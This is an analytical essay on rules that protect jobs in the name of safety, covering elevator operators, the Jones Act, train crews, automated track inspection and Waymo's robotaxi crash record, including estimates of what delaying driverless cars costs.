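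By 1963, passengers who worried about automatic elevators feared other people more than the machinery. Some young women waited to board until half a dozen people were inside. The police had no figures showing more crime in automatic elevators, but some new buildings installed cameras that a doorman watched from the lobby. Manufacturers had already tried other ways to reassure passengers. Westinghouse introduced an elevator with a recorded voice in 1954, according to Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*. Such devices gave nervous passengers an alternative to an operator, and the operators never found an ally whose safety argument was strong enough to keep them in the cars.

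### The operators who stayed

A few operators remained in the New York subway, at five stations in upper Manhattan where the platforms are as much as 180 feet underground. The transit authority, the MTA, proposed removing them in 2018 but dropped the plan after talks with the Transport Workers Union. It tried again in 2023, after installing new elevators with better security and communications, and planned to move about two dozen operators to cleaning work. A judge blocked the plan that August. According to Elevator World's *Judge Keeps NY Elevator Operators in Place With Order* (2023), she ruled that removing the operators amounted to closing a means of access to the station, and she scheduled hearings on whether it would also deny disabled riders a service.

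Nobody in this dispute claimed that passengers could not press the buttons. The union argued that riders felt safer with staff in deep, isolated stations. They may well have, but that does not show that they were safer, and the MTA says each new elevator has two cameras and a back-up battery.

The same union won a similar case in September 2026. The MTA had wanted to leave a station's token booth locked for a shift when the scheduled agent was ill or on holiday, instead of paying somebody else overtime. A borough president and a disability rights group joined the union's lawsuit. The judge blocked the policy because it denied riders with mobility and visual impairments equal access and because the MTA had not held a public hearing (Nessen, 2026, *MTA loses bid to eliminate mandatory staffing of subway token booths*).

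Yandle would expect this alliance. The union had a direct interest in the jobs, and disabled riders had a sincere complaint about access. It would be unfair to dismiss that complaint as a cover for the union's interest, since a blind passenger loses real help when the booth is empty. The office elevator operators of the 1950s had no comparable ally and no equal-access law to invoke.

### Ships that are too expensive to replace

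American seafarers have a much stronger law. The Jones Act, part of the Merchant Marine Act of 1920, is a cabotage law covering goods shipped by water between American ports. A ship carrying these goods must be built in an American shipyard, belong mainly to Americans and sail under the American flag with a mostly American crew. The law's supporters argue mainly that the country may need ships, shipyards and sailors in a war.

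The building requirement raises the price of a new ship. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service estimated that an American-built coastal container ship cost $190 million to $250 million, while a similar ship from a foreign yard cost about $30 million. Critics argue that such prices keep old and more dangerous ships at sea.

If a new ship lasts 25 years and its owner borrows at 8%, a $30 million foreign ship costs about $2.8 million a year in loan payments, and a $200 million American one about $18.7 million. Suppose an ageing ship costs $6 million a year more to fuel and repair than a new one, an invented figure. An owner who can buy abroad will replace it, but one who must buy from an American yard will keep it until the extra cost reaches $18.7 million a year or an inspector bars it from sailing.

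The fleet does look old. The Cato Institute, a think-tank that wants Congress to repeal the act, reported in 2018 that about three in four American container ships were more than 20 years old. Owners have since received several new ships, so the share is probably lower now.

The critics' main example is the *El Faro*, a 40-year-old cargo ship that left Jacksonville for Puerto Rico in September 2015 and sank in Hurricane Joaquin on 1 October. All 33 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board listed the captain's decisions first among the causes, finding that he did not do enough to avoid the storm, relied on outdated weather information and called the crew to their stations too late. Water entered a cargo hold through an open hatch and probably through damaged piping. The ship tilted, the engine lost oil pressure and stopped, and more water came in through ventilation openings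 that nobody had closed. The board also criticised the company's oversight.

A new ship with the same captain might have sunk too, so the loss of the *El Faro* does not prove that the Jones Act kills sailors. But the ship's age mattered in some ways, because it carried open lifeboats, which international rules had barred on new ships since 1986. Investigators doubted that the crew could have launched them in that weather, or that they would have protected anyone aboard. The company had already ordered two replacements for the Puerto Rico route, and the first arrived later that month.

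Defenders of the act reply that American ships are safer in other respects. The US Coast Guard licenses their officers and inspects the ships, and an injured sailor can sue an employer for negligence. Some foreign ships are registered in countries that do little to enforce safety rules. But the American inspections have a mixed record. The *Marine Electric*, a coal carrier built partly from a wartime tanker, sank off Virginia in 1983, killing 31 of its 34 crew. Inspectors had passed it with badly corroded hatch covers. After the *El Faro* sank, Coast Guard investigators criticised a programme that left much of the inspection work to private classification societies. Foreign ships also bring goods to American ports every day, so the act does not keep them out of American waters.

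The act's ocean-going fleet has fewer than 100 ships and very rarely loses one, so counting sinkings cannot settle the matter. It is more useful to consider the act's requirements separately. The crew requirement protects seafarers' jobs and brings whatever benefits American training has. The building requirement protects shipyard workers and is what makes replacing ships so expensive. A country can require domestic crews without requiring domestic building. American airlines, for example, fly domestic routes with American crews on aircraft from Europe's Airbus. Seafarers' unions have nevertheless generally defended the whole act, perhaps because they fear that Congress would not stop at repealing one part. If critics are right about old ships, seafarers bear most of the added danger.

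### Ships with nobody on board

The American crew requirement was written to exclude foreign sailors, on the assumption that a ship has a crew. With uncrewed ships, it is unclear whether it could become a rule that people must be aboard. The Coast Guard separately sets a minimum crew for each ship it inspects, and federal law reserves the posts of master and officer in charge of a watch for citizens. It is also unclear how these rules would apply to a cargo ship steered from an office, and whether the person steering it would have to be American.

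The financial incentive to try crewless ships is stronger under the Jones Act than elsewhere. The US Maritime Administration estimated in 2011 that an American crew cost about five times as much as a foreign one. Still, about 20 people can sail a ship with thousands of containers, so removing them saves far less per tonne than removing a lorry driver. Long voyages also need someone on board to repair the engine. Crewless ships are more likely to start on short coastal routes. Norway's *Yara Birkeland*, an electric container ship designed to run without a crew, entered service on one in 2022 with people still on board.

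International rules assume a crew too. The collision regulations require every ship to keep a proper look-out by sight and hearing, and lawyers disagree about whether cameras and microphones can satisfy that. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, has been writing a code for what it calls maritime autonomous surface ships. It distinguishes four degrees of autonomy:

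- a ship with automated systems and seafarers on board to take control;
- a ship that people control from elsewhere, with seafarers still on board;
- a ship that people control from elsewhere, with no seafarers on board;
- a ship whose own system makes the decisions.

During the drafting, governments agreed that a human master should be responsible for the ship in every case but need not always be on board. This still requires a person in charge, but it protects far fewer jobs than a rule requiring a crew. One master ashore might eventually look after several ships.

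The organization planned to adopt a voluntary code for cargo ships in 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030 that would take effect in 2032. The code is meant for international voyages, and the Coast Guard and Congress would still set the rules for ships trading only between American ports. American seafarers could therefore keep a crew requirement on domestic routes even if the rest of the world dropped it.

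### Two people in the cab

The modern railway rule most like the Arkansas law sets a minimum size for train crews. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety in the United States, proposed requiring at least two people on most trains. It conceded that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe than larger ones. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 and adopted a similar rule in 2024, with exceptions for some operations.

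In 2013, an oil train that a lone engineer had parked on a slope rolled into Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. Unions often cite the disaster when they argue for two-person crews. Canadian investigators found that the engineer had set too few handbrakes, but they could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the accident. The case for two-person crews rests mainly on hard-to-test judgments about rare emergencies.

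### Who should inspect the track?

A dispute about track inspection has produced much better data. Under federal rules that date from 1971, inspectors must look at most busy main lines twice a week, on foot or from a slow vehicle. Railways now also have unmanned cars that travel in ordinary trains and use lasers and sensors to measure the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails, their alignment and whether one is higher than the other.

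A railway may run inspection machines as often as it likes, but it needs permission from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), usually a waiver, to cut human inspections. The dispute between the railways and the inspectors' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes (part of the Teamsters), has therefore always been about cutting human inspections.

BNSF, one of the largest freight railways, began testing the machines in 2014. In 2018 the FRA let it reduce visual inspections on about 1,350 miles of track around the coalfields of Wyoming and Nebraska. The D.C. Circuit rejected a legal challenge to that approval in 2019. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (Fifth Circuit, 2023), BNSF reported that human inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles and the machines found 4.54. The FRA found that the machines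 identified about 200 defects for every one a person saw.

Part of that gap could arise because the rate counts defects per mile inspected, which favors less frequent inspection. Suppose one defect develops on each mile of a line every year, and that either people or machines working alone would find them all. Inspectors who pass twice a week cover each mile 104 times a year and find about one defect per 100 miles inspected. A machine that passes once a month covers it 12 times and finds about eight. The machine's rate is more than eight times as high, although both methods found every defect. But BNSF's figures differ by a factor of 454, so frequency alone cannot explain them, and the machine does seem far better at measuring geometry.

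However, the FRA told the court in 2023 that automated inspection cannot directly detect problems with drainage, vegetation, wooden ties, the bars that join rails, or switches and crossings. The union claims that the machines can detect only 26% of track defects and that the other 74% need a person, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). That figure is compatible with BNSF's, because a machine can find hundreds of times as many geometry defects as a person and still miss a loose bolt that any inspector would notice. Neither figure shows how many derailments each kind of defect causes, which matters more than the number of defects.

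Railways can already use the machines, so the dispute is over whether to keep full visual inspections alongside them or do fewer. BNSF's defect rates show that the machines are worth having, which everyone agrees on, but they are little evidence of what a railway would miss if its inspectors came less often.

The test programmes could have only partly answered that question. All the largest railways ran one between 2018 and 2022, but the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) later noted that several never reduced their visual inspections below the legal minimum. Where defect rates fell, the most likely reason is that the machines found problems earlier and crews repaired them, which could have happened without cutting visual inspections. BNSF did reduce its inspections, and its defect rate continued to fall. This is evidence that the reduction did no great harm on its lines, but not that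 it made them safer.

### The regulator, the union and the court

The FRA changed its mind more than once. In January 2021 it let BNSF continue and add its route from Chicago to Los Angeles, and said that success there could lead to further expansion. In March 2022 it refused to add the route from Chicago to Seattle, saying that an advisory committee, which included unions and railways, was working on a common recommendation. BNSF went to court, and the union joined the case on the FRA's side.

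In March 2023 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the FRA had barely explained its refusal and told it to decide again. Members of the House Transportation Committee (2023) also pressed the agency to grant the waiver. The FRA refused again in June, this time adding that BNSF had not shown that a larger waiver would improve safety. The advisory group met 11 times and gave up in early 2024 without reaching agreement.

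In *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2024), decided that June, the Fifth Circuit ordered the FRA to expand BNSF's waiver. The decision rested partly on the wording of the statute. The FRA had considered whether the waiver would improve safety, but the legal test is whether it is in the public interest and "consistent with railroad safety". A railway therefore only has to show that fewer inspections would be acceptable. The court also criticised the FRA for ignoring its own earlier reasoning, since it had known in 2021 what the machines could not detect and had approved the waiver anyway. The ruling did not establish that the machines made the extra inspections unnecessary.

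A few months later the FRA proposed requiring railways to ensure that automated inspection did not eliminate jobs, according to Trains' *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*. The FRA is a safety regulator, but here it was openly protecting jobs. Inspectors' experience may well prevent accidents, but the rule would protect their jobs even if it did not.

The change of administration in 2025 helped the railways. In April their trade association asked for a waiver covering all its members, and on 5 December the FRA granted a narrower five-year version.

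| | Standard rule for busy main lines | Railways' request | Waiver of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Machine inspections of geometry | Optional | Monthly | Monthly |
| If too many defects appear | Not applicable | Return to the standard rule after two bad months | Return to it the following week |

Under the waiver, the machines may find no more than 2 geometry defects per 100 miles, and no more than 0.1 severe defects, meaning those that would force trains to slow by at least two speed classes. On a group of lines where the machine tests 500 miles, that allows ten ordinary defects and no severe ones. A railway that exceeds either limit loses the right to reduce inspections on that group until it is back within the limits. A railway could try to make its figures look better by imposing a temporary speed restriction before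 the machine arrives and lifting it afterwards without repairs, but the FRA specifically forbids this.

This combines a performance standard with a human-presence rule, since a person must still inspect the track every week however few defects the machines find. The FRA said that weekly inspections were the most common frequency in the test programmes and that it wanted to see wider results before allowing fewer. It also said it needed data to confirm the railways' claims that the change would catch defects earlier, reduce injuries to inspectors and improve efficiency. A weekly inspection seems a sensible compromise while those data are missing. The Long Island Rail Road has combined weekly inspections with geometry cars under a waiver dating from the 1970s, although commuter lines carry very different trains.

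Leffler's *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests as CSX Prepares July 2026* reported that CSX planned to begin on parts of its network on 1 July 2026. The World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026) argued that the machines could greatly improve safety if railways used them alongside human inspectors, but that CSX was using them to cut jobs. The union similarly wants railways to run the machines more often and keep visual inspections as they are, which would probably be the safest arrangement and also the most expensive.

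The delay between the FRA's approval of the first test programmes in 2018 and the 2025 waiver did not keep a safer machine off the tracks, but it directly cost the railways savings on inspections, some of which they might have spent on more machines or repairs. Inspectors also spent more time on the tracks, where trains can hit them.

Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on the line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, on 2 August 2026, and freight trains derailed just west of the city on 11 August and 23 October. But two others had derailed there earlier in the year, and the railway told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced its human inspections in the region. The derailments are therefore not evidence against fewer inspections. A good safety record there would not be evidence for them either, because the FRA will not accept data from a railway that keeps its old inspection schedule as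 proof that other railways can manage with fewer human inspections.

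## Whether the machine is safer, and what a delay costs

The derailments near Altoona could not show whether fewer track inspections were dangerous, because nobody knew how many trains would have derailed anyway. Crashes involving driverless cars raise the same problem, but the data are much better. Companies must report these crashes to the federal government, and Waymo also publishes how far its cars drive. The GAO found nothing comparable for automated ports. Nobody has randomly assigned taxi trips to machines and people, as hospitals can do with patients to test a medical AI, so researchers have to compare two sets of records that different people kept for different purposes.

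### From a crash count to a crash rate

Companies filed 1,692 of the reports between July 2021 and December 2024 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed them in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 separate incidents. The researchers excluded 239 because the car was off the public road, a person was driving, or no real crash had happened (in one case, a parking gate's arm came down on a car). They excluded two more because the reports were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 of these to the police.

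Waymo's driverless cars account for 372 of the 736 crashes. They drove about 50 million miles in that time, so they had 7.4 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, but the two rates are not comparable because Waymo also had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would report. If we count only the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported, Waymo had 64, or 1.28 per million miles, which is less than a third of the human rate.

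Crash rates can also mislead when they count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for robotaxis. In 2022 Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts how many of its own vehicles crash, so its rate is comparable to the 3.3 figure. Using 1.9 would make human drivers look over 40% safer than they are.

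People also fail to report many of their crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so every 100 in police records represent about 147 that happened. Waymo's researchers adjusted for this by raising the human rate for injury crashes, while Teoh and colleagues left out the machine's minor crashes.

The human benchmark should come from the roads the machine drives on, because crowded city streets have more crashes per mile than suburbs. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and give more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of a city where their cars drive most. They cannot match the time of day, since the mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is fair for estimating what happens when machines replace human drivers as a whole, but a machine could beat this average and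 still be worse than a careful, sober driver.

Severe crashes matter most and are the hardest to overlook, but they are also rare, so comparing them takes many more miles.

### How much less often Waymo's cars crash

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. This is Waymo's own research, but it passed peer review and uses crash reports that anyone can download. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles than human drivers would have had (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common.

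Waymo has since extended the comparison to June 2026 and 271 million miles. The table shows injury crashes of the main types.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
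| With a vehicle alongside | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following from another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear, and usually somebody else runs into the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers do. Waymo's cars were also rear-ended 40% less often, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, based on crash reports, found that other drivers made serious mistakes in many of the crashes, while Waymo's own mistakes almost always came from excessive caution.

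The 95% fall in serious-injury crashes is based on a small number of cases. Waymo's rates imply that its cars were in about three such crashes, where human drivers would have been in 58. A count of three is compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, which is still very large.

Teoh and colleagues estimate that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall than human drivers would have had (60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the cars had two crashes, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers. The sample is too small to confirm some of Waymo's claims, particularly on cyclists. Waymo's cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected, but the interval runs from 62% fewer to more than three times as many.

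Much of the gap between Waymo's numbers and IIHS's comes from San Francisco. IIHS's injury-crash rates for human drivers, divided by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes, are 1.96 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.54 in Los Angeles, close to Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. In San Francisco, the same correction gives 1.87, but Waymo uses 6.71. IIHS covered the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo focused on the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo's approach is a better match in principle, but more than half of the 1,023 injury crashes it expects from human drivers depend on its San Francisco benchmark. With the lower figure for that city, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 71% instead of 82%.

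Insurance claims offer another check, because people whose cars are hit have a financial reason to file a claim even if nobody calls the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which often brake automatically, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so better human-driven cars have not closed much of the gap.

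Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than better driving. Of the 64 reportable Waymo crashes, 31 involved a car with nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found an injury in 28% of serious crashes involving driverless cars from any company, compared with 66% for human drivers. Among driverless cars with someone inside, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set them off also fell by 82%.

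IIHS had no stake in Waymo's success, but it had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and on crash narratives that the companies wrote. Those narratives may be biased in the automated cars' favour. When Jang had a language model sort crash narratives, it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which other data showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. People probably read more carefully than the model did. Even if IIHS missed a third of Waymo's reportable crashes, so that the true number was 96 instead of 64, Waymo's rate would still be 53% below human drivers' rate.

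Waymo's cars almost certainly crash less often than the average driver on the streets where they operate, and they probably have between two-thirds and four-fifths fewer injury crashes.

### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are much harder to compare because they are rare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the American road death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. A fleet can therefore drive a long way without a death and still be no safer than human drivers.

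Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If deaths happen at a rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

e^(−rn)

If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So n miles without a death show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles therefore takes 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million, miles without a death.

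Waymo's cars have now passed that distance, but the rule applies only if nobody has died. In January 2025 a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a junction in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. The Waymo was not at fault, but the crash counts because the benchmark also includes crashes in which the driver was blameless. One death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to about 525 million.

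The national rate may also be the wrong benchmark. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on comparable roads, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national rate partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver. To show that it beats this rate, a fleet would need only about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, or 215 million with one. IIHS found none in Waymo's first 50 million miles, but average human drivers would have had a one in three chance of doing as well.

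Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test statistically for a difference in death rates. Its cars now add 100 million miles about every six months, so an answer may come within a year or two. That answer will apply to a mixture of old and new software, because the company pools the miles from every version.

### Other companies, freeways and trucks

Waymo's good record does not show that driverless cars in general are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared two fleets in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than human drivers, while those of Cruise, then owned by General Motors, crashed significantly more often. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and the company stopped its driverless service that month.

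Other companies publish little or no mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Jang partly got around this by looking at the kinds of crashes the cars have instead of the number. In serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars from all companies struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers the ratio is 100 to 100, since every such crash has one striking driver and one struck driver. Without the dominant operator, the figure for driverless cars was 14, with an interval from 0 to 45. This suggests that the smaller fleets also rarely run into the car ahead, but a fleet could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash too often.

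The evidence for driverless trucks is much weaker than for driverless cars. Waymo's comparisons leave out freeways, where long-distance trucks do most of their driving, because its cars have covered too few miles there. Excessive caution is also more dangerous on a freeway. A car that stops unexpectedly, as one Waymo did near the Golden Gate Bridge, may have traffic approaching at 65 miles an hour. No truck operator appears to have published a comparison on anything like Waymo's scale. The company Aurora began hauling freight without a driver in Texas only in 2025.

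Truck drivers are also harder to beat on safety than the average motorist, because they are professionals who seldom drive drunk. Heavy trucks are so likely to kill the people they hit that deaths matter more than minor crashes in judging their safety. A hypothetical fleet of 100 trucks, each covering 200,000 miles a year, would need more than 12 years to drive 250 million miles. Until then, the safety case for driverless trucks rests mostly on reasoning, for example that a machine does not get tired. The argument that automated ports would injure fewer people was also plausible, so plausibility is not enough to show that driverless trucks are safer.

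### Failures that crash rates miss

A driverless car can do harm without hitting anything, for example by passing a school bus that has stopped to let children cross. NHTSA began investigating Waymo over this in October 2025. Austin school officials documented 19 violations, including one in which a car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing. That December Waymo announced a recall of more than 3,000 cars for a software update, which it said it had finished in November. Most of the violations came after that, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked.

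Driverless cars have also got in the way of emergency crews. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA told the industry it had found "a clear pattern" of this. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency's head called such failures "a functional insufficiency" in the letter, which is quoted in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

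The worst incident happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of the city. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

On 4 July 2026 more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks and blocked it for hours, KQED reported. Dozens stalled in the traffic afterwards. Some ran out of battery and had to be towed, and one drove over a lit firework and caught fire, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had welcomed Waymo onto Market Street a year earlier, called on regulators to adapt. Later that month he stood beside Congressman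 Kevin Mullin as Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

These failures would have to hurt many people to cancel the gain from fewer crashes. When Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, the company estimated that they were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. Nothing suggests that stalled cars do that much harm, although nobody counts the patients harmed by late ambulances.

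Automated cars may compare less well with human drivers as fleets grow, because cars running similar software can fail in the same minute, while human drivers make their mistakes separately. Crash records from ordinary weeks don't show this risk. A blackout that strands 1,500 cars today might strand 15,000 in a few years, perhaps during an earthquake, when the streets need to be clear.

### What a year of delay costs

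If a machine is safer, the cost of keeping it off the road is the distance it would have driven, multiplied by the difference in crash rates:

crashes avoided = M × (r_h − r_m)

where

- M is the number of machine miles forgone;
- r_h is the human crash rate per mile on the same roads;
- r_m is the machine's crash rate per mile.

Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, or 208 million a year. If a ban took all of them off the road for a year and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 42 more serious crashes (208 × (0.21 − 0.01)), based on Waymo's own rates of 0.21 per million miles for human drivers and 0.01 for its cars. The table repeats the calculation for other outcomes and for a fleet ten times as large.

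| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate per million miles | Extra crashes in a year, 208 million miles | Extra crashes in a year, 2.08 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 42 | 416 |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 645 | 6,450 |
| Any injury, with the lower San Francisco benchmark | 2.30 | 0.67 | 340 | 3,400 |

Deaths would be only a small part of this. At the human rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would have four or five fatal crashes in 208 million miles a year. If the machine halved that number, which nobody has yet shown it would do, a year's delay would mean two or three more deaths at today's scale and about 23 at ten times that scale.

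The larger fleet is plausible. Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 cars, according to an October headline in Claims Journal. But 2.08 billion miles would be less than 0.1% of American driving.

The larger figure is also the better guide to a delay that holds back growth. Suppose a fleet would drive 200 million miles in its first year, 400 million in its second, 800 million in its third and 1.6 billion every year after that. If a law postpones the start by a year, each stage arrives a year late, and the miles lost add up to 1.6 billion, not 200 million. A short delay to a small programme that was going to grow can therefore lose many more miles than the programme would have driven during the delay.

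This sum may overstate the harm from a single state's delay. While driverless cars are scarce, a company that cannot use them in Illinois can send them to Texas, where they will prevent crashes instead. Illinois loses that benefit, but the country as a whole loses little until the company has more cars than places to run them.

### What shrinks the gain

The calculation assumes that each machine mile replaces a mile that a person would have driven. As with ride-hailing, some will not, because the cars drive empty between fares and some passengers would otherwise have stayed at home or taken a bus or train, which is much safer per passenger than a car. If s is the share of machine miles that do replace human driving, the sum becomes

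crashes avoided = M × (s × r_h − r_m)

If only half of Waymo's miles replaced human driving, Waymo would avoid about 20 serious crashes a year at today's scale instead of 42, and about 250 injury crashes instead of 645. The gain would disappear if that share fell to 5% for serious crashes, or 18% for injury crashes. With the lower San Francisco benchmark, the threshold for injury crashes would be 29%.

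Waymo argues that its service would cause a net rise in crashes only if total driving increased by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. This understates its case, because a car with 82% fewer crashes per mile would have to drive about five and a half miles for every human mile it replaced before crashes rose.

Neither sum includes the effect of extra traffic on everyone else. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as one between two drivers who swerved around it. Barrios and colleagues found that road deaths rose after ride-hailing arrived, which they explained mainly by extra traffic. Teoh and colleagues warn that more robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the safety benefit. The effect is probably again largest in dense cities, which could charge for empty miles or for driving in the centre without keeping robotaxis out.

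The number of crashes a robotaxi prevents also depends on whom it replaces. A sober ride-hailing driver in a new car may be safer than the average motorist, so replacing one would prevent fewer crashes than the benchmark implies, while replacing a drunk driver would prevent many more. Waymo says that no public data allow a proper comparison with such ride-hailing drivers.

### An early forecast of the cost of waiting

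*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND, is the best-known estimate of how many lives might be lost by delaying driverless cars. It compares allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The comparison was run under hundreds of assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Under nearly all of them, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands.

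Round numbers illustrate their reasoning. Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year and machines could take over a tenth of all driving, which accounts for 4,000 of the deaths. Machines that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, and machines that are 90% safer would save 3,600. A country that waits ten years for the better machines loses 4,000 people the early ones would have saved, and gains nothing by waiting if the early machines would have improved just as fast on the road.

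A backlash could undermine this argument. If a bad crash involving an early machine turned the public against the technology and delayed the better one by 14 months, the delay would cancel out the 4,000 lives saved. This is a realistic worry. Teoh and colleagues point out that Uber's 2018 crash, which killed a pedestrian, and Cruise's 2023 crash were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes.

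Self-driving cars have spread slowly since 2017, and Waymo's account for less than 0.01% of the miles driven in America. But the choice between a slightly safer machine now and a much safer one later has hardly come up, because Waymo's fleet, the only large one with a public record, already has between 68% and 95% fewer crashes than human drivers, depending on the kind of crash. Kalra and Groves's strictest threshold was 90%, so for Waymo on city streets, their case for an early start is stronger than they could have known. That case doesn't extend to a company that has published no mileage, because nobody can tell whether its cars are even 10% safer.

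### Testing a safety objection

Whether the objector has a job to protect does not settle whether the objection is sound. Three questions help to tell.

**Does the objector hold people to the same standard?** In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state road-safety offices, complained in July that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. An objector who cites one injury to a child as proof that the cars are unsafe applies a double standard, unless he would also take human drivers off the road after one injury. But the same standard can call for different responses. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses very often, and the police fine them one at a time. If a driverless fleet keeps doing it after a software fix, a regulator has good reason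 to deal with the whole fleet at once.

A person in every car would have helped in the San Francisco blackout by driving stalled cars out of the way. Requiring that firefighters be able to move the cars themselves, or that companies keep enough staff nearby to retrieve them, would achieve much of the same at far lower cost. Mullin's bill takes this approach, with hotlines and training for emergency crews, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed*. The evidence that a person on board prevents ordinary crashes is poor. Chen and Shladover found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less per mile than automated cars with a human supervisor, although the supervised cars came from several companies and some of their software was probably less mature. Companies can prevent school bus violations by keeping the cars off school bus routes while the buses are running. A statewide ban would also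 prevent the violations, but the crashes that the cars would have avoided would still happen.

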